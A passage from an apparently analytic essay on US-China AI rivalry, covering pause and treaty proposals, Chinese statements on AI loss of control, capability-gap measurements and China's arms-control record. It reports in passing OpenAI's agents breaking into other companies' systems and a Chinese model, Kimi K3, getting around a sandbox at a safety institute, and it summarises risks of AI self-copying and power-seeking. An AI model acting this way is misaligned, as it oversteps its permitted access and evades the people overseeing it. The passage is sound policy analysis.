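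The Soviet record is mixed evidence on whether a country that is behind will negotiate. Moscow signed the agreements of 1963 when it was well behind in nuclear weapons, but it and Washington did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after years of Soviet buildup had roughly closed the gap. By analogy, a lagging China might soon agree to a hotline or a ban on some dangerous activity, but refuse limits on its most capable models until it was closer to the United States. Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could frighten China into acting before the gap grew.

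On balance, the case that controls slow China down is stronger than the case that they make it more willing to agree. Their supporters often want both effects. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for example, recommends extending the lead to buy time and to gain leverage. A government that only wants time can tighten the controls without saying when they will end, but one that wants an agreement needs to convince Beijing of what it would have to do for them to be eased.

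Lifland's plan reverses McGuire's order by starting with an American pause. The pause would use up some of America's lead, but it would also test whether distrust of American motives keeps China from agreeing. If China kept racing during the pause, McGuire's view of its priorities would look much stronger.

### First steps

Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think that American companies must first agree on what "paced" development means. They could define it by what models can do, by how much computing power goes to research, or by how companies divide resources between running existing models and building new ones. The companies would then need a way to check compliance, and the US government would have to allow them to coordinate, enforce the rules on every company, and extend the arrangement to other countries. As of September 2026, Trump had indicated that he was not interested.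 Leicht and Singer also caution that the science of verification is young and that nobody knows what is technically possible.

The Center for American Progress would not wait for all of this before talking to China. It argues that the two governments need a shared interest more than trust, and that the Communist Party has one because a runaway AI could cause chaos that threatens its rule. The Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out an unsafe model than about its own companies. Before the September talks, the think tank recommended that American officials brief the Chinese on the attack by OpenAI's agents and ask directly whether China would consider pacing.

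It also proposed a channel for urgent warnings, regular meetings on pacing and a joint statement by the two presidents. The White House has since announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would be harder to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" rather than ordinary technological competition. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had called for that distinction in late August, in a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks. A narrow definition would help ease Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment, and the two sides could broaden it later.

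CCTV's other condition was that any rules must bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress considers this mostly met, because Washington had already restricted the release of some American models while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone. That seems generous, since CCTV also wanted the United States to investigate its companies and open them to outside audits, and the administration was still keeping its framework for approving models secret. Publishing the framework would reduce the American lead only slightly and would give Beijing a way to check that the rules bind American companies.

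The think tank also proposes that both countries publish their research on alignment and controlling AI. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer.

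## What Chinese leaders and experts say about losing control of AI

MIRI's treaty requires Chinese leaders to fear superintelligence itself, whichever country builds it. A conditional slowdown could work with less fear, but they would still need some reason of their own to accept limits. Chinese officials and scientists have talked about AI escaping human control for years, and the official language has grown stronger since 2024. But only Xi Jinping and the people around him can commit the country, and they have been much vaguer about this risk than the scientists and standards writers below them.

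### Xi and his security minister

Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He also used the phrase "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk in AI specifically. In January he had raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. Outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, so a public speech is better evidence of what he is willing to say.

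Arcesati could not tell from Xi's speech whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way that safety researchers abroad do. She saw one hint that they do in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the prominence of those risks was new. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list with other topics.

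Two months later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers. He listed six main risks, including threats to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen put social stability first, which he thought deepfakes and influence operations could ruin, and cyber threats second. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, but did not mention human extinction.

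The security minister would probably have given more space to loss of control if the leadership had decided it was among the gravest dangers facing China. He wrote his list after Xi's speech, and after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. But a security minister could be expected to write about security threats, so the list doesn't prove that the leadership dismisses loss of control.

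### Standards and rules

The most detailed official statements on losing control of AI come from TC260, a national standards committee under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In its AI safety framework of September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later it added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopted a principle of "preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website explained as guarding against threats to human survival.

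TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on September 14. In the preface, the committee says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and asks for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. This is close to what Amodei had written about American laboratories. But the committee also makes promoting AI innovation its "first priority" (第一要务), and it doesn't suggest in the preface that anyone slow self-improvement down.

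The framework is guidance and has no legal force. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (Hangzhou Net, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Chinese developers therefore have a reason to follow it, although regulators could care much more about some parts than others.

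Regulators have gone further with AI agents, which act for their users with less supervision than a chatbot. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting an agent's improper behavior, intervening to block it, and recovering afterward. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, and users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These rules cover agents already in use. They would help against an early, clumsy escape attempt, but they don't address whether anyone should build a system too capable to stop.

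China is still researching a broader AI law. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals humans don't expect and even threaten human survival.

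In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The expert commentary on the regulator's website had mentioned human survival earlier, but far more officials look to *Qiushi* for guidance. The essay also combines misaligned goals, rapid improvement and human survival in a single argument, roughly the one MIRI makes. Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", so the essay may match MIRI's argument less closely than the English suggests.

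The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan leads up to it with forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The essay then turns to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures in which a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture investment in the industry.

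Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down either. The essay recommends leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, drawing red lines, and building systems for early warning and emergency response, but it does not specify where the red lines should be. It criticizes "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and proposes that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. That order would be sensible for most diplomacy, but it is a slow way to prepare for an intelligence explosion, because limits on frontier models are among the most sensitive subjects and would come near the end.

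Some people may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, jacquesthibs adds. The text partly supports this reading, since Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech at length and presents his four proposals as the guide to action, but does not attribute the sentence about human survival to him. But *Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors clearly did not regard it as a slip. The essay is good evidence that people in the Party may now discuss AI as a threat to human survival, but much weaker evidence that Xi believes it is one.

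The website had already published a commentary on the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?"), retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth into them. Zhong explained that such a machine would have no malice but would remove whatever stood in its way. The commentary also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that humans lose control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated.

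So at least some Party writers understand the problem of misaligned goals much as Western researchers do. But Zhong drew a different conclusion, arguing that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI, and that the attack showed the United States paid too little attention to safety. A reader could accept all of this and think the danger came mainly from American companies.

### Who tests Chinese models

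Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic risks have had a formal platform since February 2025, when they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside an AI summit in Paris. The most thorough study of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews. The association brings together Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several government-linked research bodies. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

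The association mainly represents China in talks with other countries' safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it largely because it wants a part in global discussions. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

Some members do test models themselves, for problems ranging from answers that embarrass the government to willingness to help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's. Clark works for a competitor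 of the Chinese developers and had no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese laboratory. But his remark is about results in general and includes no scores, so it doesn't show how demanding the tests are or what happens to a model that does badly.

Regular testing across the industry still has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center, said as much on state television when the third framework came out. China urgently needed routine professional tests of models' safety guardrails, he said in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official researcher, Li Yangchun, said in the same report that China had built an evaluation system combining companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If so, it does not yet include all the routine tests that Wang wants. There is plenty to check, since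 China has nearly 1,000 large language models by a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke (2026) cites in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. The Chinese government has not proposed anything like the monitors that Amodei wants inside every frontier company. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets foreigners test them too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Publishing weights also lets anyone modify a model and pass it on with little oversight.

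China now has people who could discuss extreme risks with American evaluators in the same technical language, which could help with a treaty. It had few such people a few years ago. But if Wang is right about the gaps in routine testing, Xi may not learn from his own regulators how close Chinese models are to escaping control. The treaty depends on Xi fearing that loss of control, and his fear might then have to come from advisers, foreign test results or an accident.

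### Scientists and engineers

Chinese scientists have been more direct than officials. A small group of them began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures later joined the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

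Their influence is real but hard to measure. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading scientists' views, points out that Xi does not set all Chinese policy and that intellectual leaders help to frame it. In 2025, Singer and colleagues thought that the safety association's members might already be influencing what Xi said. His language has since moved closer to the members' views. That fits Singer and colleagues' account, but the attack by OpenAI's agents and the progress of Chinese models could have had the same effect without the members' influence.

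People inside the companies often have other fears. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a viral blog post that Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026. He expected AI to equal him at his own specialty within six months to a year. He imagined a future in which a few companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had only a feeble version, and he especially did not want Anthropic in control. He kept working, writing that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" because other companies would build the technology anyway.

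Liu is one engineer and does not speak for DeepSeek, but his reasoning is the same as that of the American employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. A verified slowdown would remove his reason for racing, though one that left Anthropic in front would make his other fear worse.

### How much of it to believe

Skeptics think official safety talk serves China's diplomacy. Xi used the Shanghai conference to promote the new World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body that Schaefer sees as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules. A country that wants to lead on AI governance has to show that it takes other countries' worries seriously. Lu could not say whether Beijing's new emphasis was strategic or opportunistic. The TC260 framework is also aimed at foreign readers, since the English translation takes up more than half of the document.

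If Chinese leaders only wanted to look responsible abroad, they would have had little reason to impose duties on Chinese developers through the guidelines for agents, which would impress few foreigners. They would also have had little reason to let the Party's own journal, *Qiushi*, warn of a threat to human survival. The *Qiushi* essay is about global governance and repeats many of Beijing's diplomatic positions, but officials at home read the journal to learn what the Party thinks.

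It is also unclear what Chinese leaders mean by "control". Arcesati notes that "controllability" has been a theme of Chinese AI policy for years and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A promise to keep AI "under human control" could therefore mean censoring it more strictly. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before Xi's speech suggested another meaning, preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone relying on Xi's speech, but much less of one for the TC260 framework, because an AI that copies itself and seeks power is out of control in the sense that Western researchers use.

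The objection that growth comes first is the hardest to answer. The standards committee, Qing Yuan and Zhong all warn about AI and then insist on developing it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. People who believe that will support guardrails, emergency plans and perhaps a hotline, but they will not give up frontier AI. The American government, which wants growth too, has not offered to give up frontier AI either. Beijing also distrusts those who call for restraint. A center at Fudan University, for example, connected Anthropic's call for a pause with the company's plans to sell shares.

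Lu gives a reason to think this could change. She says officials treated the dangers of frontier models as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind, and began to take them more seriously as Chinese models caught up. If she is right, Chinese leaders will worry more as their own models become more capable, and incidents like Kimi K3's will add to that worry. This is a problem for McGuire, who wants to widen the American lead before negotiating, because chip controls might make Beijing more afraid of American AI but delay its concern about Chinese models.

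### Human-level AI without superintelligence

On LessWrong, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI as capable as people and are organizing themselves around it, but do not really expect AI far beyond that. Chinese technologists disagree about this. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, described a "faith gap" in the industry, where people constantly talked about human-level AI without believing in it. The Wire China has since called it a misconception that China is not serious about human-level AI.

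Some people in China talk about superintelligence. In a 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive made it his company's goal. A column in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, treated the speech as a break with the practical tone of other big Chinese firms. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, an interview with Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The interviewer began by contrasting people's enthusiasm for human-level AI with the way they talk about superintelligence, so the Party's newspaper clearly distinguishes between the two.

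Chinese researchers are also working on AI that improves itself, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that they picture something quite different from the rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion that worries Amodei and MIRI.

The argument for a halt treaty depends on that intelligence explosion happening. A Chinese leader who expects AI to level off at about human ability has no reason to believe MIRI's warning that the winner of the race would die along with the loser. Such a leader could accept agreements against misuse and accidents but would see little point in a halt.

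Such a leader might still agree to ban superintelligence alone, since China would lose little by giving up something that nobody in Beijing expected to build. MIRI's draft would restrict far more, because its low limit on training would also stop China from developing the human-level AI it wants. A narrower ban would be easier to sign but harder to enforce without such a limit. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible would also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors search for it in Chinese data centers.

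## Whether China is racing to superintelligence, and how far behind it is

There is strong evidence that China is hurrying to put AI into its factories and to free itself from American suppliers. It can do both without trying to build superintelligence first, and the evidence that its leaders want superintelligence is much weaker, although some Chinese companies do. Bessent's argument that the United States can't pause because China won't assumes that both countries are racing to build it.

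### Signs that Beijing has other priorities

"AI Plus" is the Chinese government's policy of spreading AI through nearly every industry. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from July 2025, describes a strategy of getting ahead in the use of AI, where China can build on its strengths in manufacturing and logistics. Beijing has also greatly expanded its support for robots and self-driving vehicles. These aims require cheap, reliable models and many chips to run them, but not the world's best model.

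China promotes the use of AI through AI Plus, but it could still be racing to superintelligence. The White House also wants people everywhere to use American AI, while American laboratories race to build better models.

The finances of Chinese laboratories are more telling. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and later announced plans to raise more capital by also listing in Shanghai, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's AI testing center. One of the country's best laboratories would hardly need to raise money from stock market investors if the state were paying for a Manhattan Project.

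DeepSeek doesn't look like the center of a national crash program either. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of fewer than 50,000. A secret project elsewhere would not show up in these figures.

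Beijing has also turned away American chips. By May 2026, five months after Trump signaled that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, Washington had reportedly issued licenses to some Chinese firms, but no H200s had reportedly arrived. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* attributes the lack of deliveries to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. In November Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, and he thought it was "probably many years behind" in that effort (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

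Beijing's restrictions on buying American chips are good evidence that it expects a long race, and weaker evidence that it isn't racing at all. A government that expected someone to win in the next year or two would surely take every chip it could get. In a longer race, refusing them makes sense. Rhodium Group explains that Beijing does not want its security to depend on its main adversary. And if China improves its own chips and Washington responds by allowing sales of better American ones, China gets better chips from both countries.

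### Signs that Chinese companies are racing

Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, feels he has no choice but to join an arms race. Investors also seem to expect a lot from future models. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing to $65 billion by mid-July 2026, more than 600 times its previous year's revenue.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced that month, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) says in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this makes it almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. Kimi K3 is also among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. That skill could help a company automate its own research, the process that worries Amodei and MIRI.

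Some companies have also broken American rules to get hardware. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers have moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, though smugglers probably charge more. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two obscure Chinese firms as proxies to obtain the main component of its processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

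CSIS notes that three major American developers have reported attempts to copy their models through distillation, and that the US government has accused China of being behind them. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. On one popular index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. The writer scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of this, but adds that catching up is easier than leading and that companies can train for well-known tests.

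Smuggling chips and copying rivals show how badly Chinese companies want to keep up, but they are weak evidence of a plan to reach superintelligence first. A company also needs chips to serve its existing customers, and one that learns from a rival's outputs will find it hard to pass that rival.

China could still change its aims. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected China to have a clear path to competing once its leaders took human-level AI seriously, unless American laboratories became much more secure. Any plan that relies on China's present priorities could fail quickly if an American breakthrough changed them.

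### How many months behind?

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Five months later, Huxiu found no Chinese model in the top ten of a widely used ranking. China had lost some ground in between, but much of the contrast comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

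CAISI (2026) uses a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI fits these numbers to thousands of results, then looks for the date when an American model first matched the ability of today's best Chinese model.

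CAISI scored China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in a similar way. On its index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The company Artificial Analysis instead chooses the weight of each test in its index. It gives more weight to tests of agents and coding, so scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

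The estimates below for three Chinese models of 2026 come from CAISI's results and scaling01's calculations.

| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Tests that DeepSeek selected | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | US government tests | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | US government tests, overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | US government tests, hacking only | About 4 |
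| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Private tests are better evidence, because developers can prepare for public ones and the best models now get nearly everything right on some of them. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked the ones that favored American models.

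Kimi K3 is an extreme example of a Chinese model whose lag behind American models depends on the task. It took first place in a ranking of web-page coding based on human preferences, but solved only about 39% of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, on which some American models score close to 90% (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model never gained full control of a target in 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. It would therefore be reasonable to say that China had caught up when assessing the risk to web designers' jobs, but not when assessing the risk of cyberwar.

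News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and the last few points near the top of a test may represent the hardest tasks.

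The gap also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows when an American one does. By December 8, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Huxiu compares this 18-point gap with one of only four points in January, but the two gaps are not on the same scale. Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, giving 60% of the weight to private questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), which is higher than the best Chinese score in December, even though Chinese models have not become worse since then.

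Some of the widening is real. In the little over a month before December 8, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

All of these measures use released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its official release. American companies also test their models more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

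### Looking back and looking forward

Most published figures for China's lag measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. But someone planning a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach today's American level. The two numbers are the same only if both countries improve at the same steady pace.

In July, scaling01 estimated from trend lines that Kimi K3 was about six months behind on Epoch AI's index. But scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, a lag of eleven months from its release, with a likely range of about nine to fourteen. The forecast relies on a few data points, and an American pause would change the trend because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy.

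The difference grows when the leader speeds up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The top score had previously risen by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic made a year's worth of progress in five months. A Chinese laboratory that matched Fable 5 in November would be five months behind, measured from when Anthropic reached that score, but at the older pace it would need a full year to reach Fable 5.2.

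The late-2026 evidence still fits the estimate that China is six months to a year behind the United States in general ability. I would put more weight on the upper half of that range when judging how long the United States could safely wait, because that depends on the future gap.

### The gap in computing power

McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, compared with 72% in the United States, a ratio of about one to seven. The figures are compatible because McGuire counts what China makes in a year, while Epoch AI counts where chips have gone, including chips China imported. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict further in November.

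China's AI chip output is uncertain. Rhodium Group reported that US government sources expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while others projected 700,000 or more by counting parts from TSMC. Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July that year.

If two countries have equally good models, the one with far fewer chips could still run much less AI. Efficient models can make up for some of the shortage. In CAISI's spring tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December that advantage had largely disappeared, at least on Artificial Analysis' tests, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. If Chinese models remain expensive to run, that will hold back AI Plus as well as frontier research.

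The chip shortage could matter even more as AI takes over research. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. A laboratory with more chips can run more AI systems to do research, so the American lead may grow faster than past trends suggest.

### What the gap does to each plan

Americans who favor racing often rely on two arguments, one that requires the gap with China to be small and one that requires it to be large. If China is close behind, the United States would risk losing its lead by pausing, but it also has little hope of the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner and McGuire want. If China is far behind, dominance looks more achievable, but so does a pause of several months. A nine-month lead would allow a three-month pause with time to spare, but not the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would be valuable.

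Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt America's position. If so, even a short lead would not be a reason to skip them.

A halt would stop the United States from pulling further ahead of China, but it could also keep China in second place. Which matters more to China's leaders depends partly on whether they think they are catching up. In July, trend lines on Artificial Analysis' index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, so a halt would have looked like giving up a likely victory. On Epoch AI's index, the lines never crossed. A Chinese leader who believed that forecast, or who saw the gap widen in the autumn, would have more reason to want a halt before China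 fell further behind.

Washington has the opposite incentive, since a government that is pulling ahead has less reason to stop. If the two governments consider only their positions in the race, they may never want a halt at the same time. For both to want one, they would also need to fear the technology, or find terms that gave the country that is behind something besides second place.

AI Plus suggests that those terms might include chips for running AI models. With enough of them, China could accept limits on training and still put existing models to work throughout its economy. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to run finished models well and train large ones poorly. Selling China more chips of that kind would help it use AI across its economy, which is the race it has most clearly chosen to run, and would help it less in building a frontier model.

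## China's record of joining and keeping international agreements

A deal that gave China chips in return for limits on training would be useful only if China kept to the limits. McGuire doubts that it would because he considers its record of keeping arms control commitments "poor", but he gives no examples. The Chinese government claims in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) that it has signed or ratified more than 20 arms control treaties and strictly complies with them.

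The most detailed accusations come from the US State Department's annual compliance report, which is hardly neutral either. The 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. American officials use "violation" only when they have determined that a country broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. Some of their evidence is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence for its charges.

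### Nuclear and missile exports

China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of five recognized nuclear powers. It promised to export nuclear material only under international safeguards and not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Other governments rely mostly on their intelligence agencies to check whether China keeps these promises.

China had earlier helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons program (Congressional Research Service, 2023), and it did not stop at once. In 1995 it reportedly sold Pakistan unsafeguarded ring magnets, which centrifuges use to enrich uranium. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Congressional Research Service, 1996) lists such transfers as possible breaches of the treaty. The Clinton administration decided against sanctions, and in May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The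 State Department's 2025 chapter on the treaty examines Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria, but not China.

China's promises on missiles are looser. It never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of 35 countries with no verification system, but it agreed to follow its export guidelines. Lincy (2021), a specialist in weapons proliferation, told a congressional commission that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after China made a series of pledges beginning in the mid-1990s.

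American officials found that in 2018 Chinese companies were still supplying controlled items to missile programs in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. Washington raised several cases with Beijing in 2022, and most remained unresolved a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation*. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the State Department sanctioned Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile program in April and September 2024. The department's 2024 and 2025 reports leave the subject out, but given those sanctions, the omission may not reflect an improvement.

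The Chinese government therefore mostly stopped making the transfers itself, but did much less to stop Chinese companies. Its defenders can blame weak export controls, while critics suspect that it deliberately ignores sales to friendly countries such as Pakistan. Which explanation is right may not matter much for an AI agreement, since Beijing would have to control the companies that own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers.

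### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last acknowledged nuclear test. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until both do. A worldwide network of sensors already monitors for explosions, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

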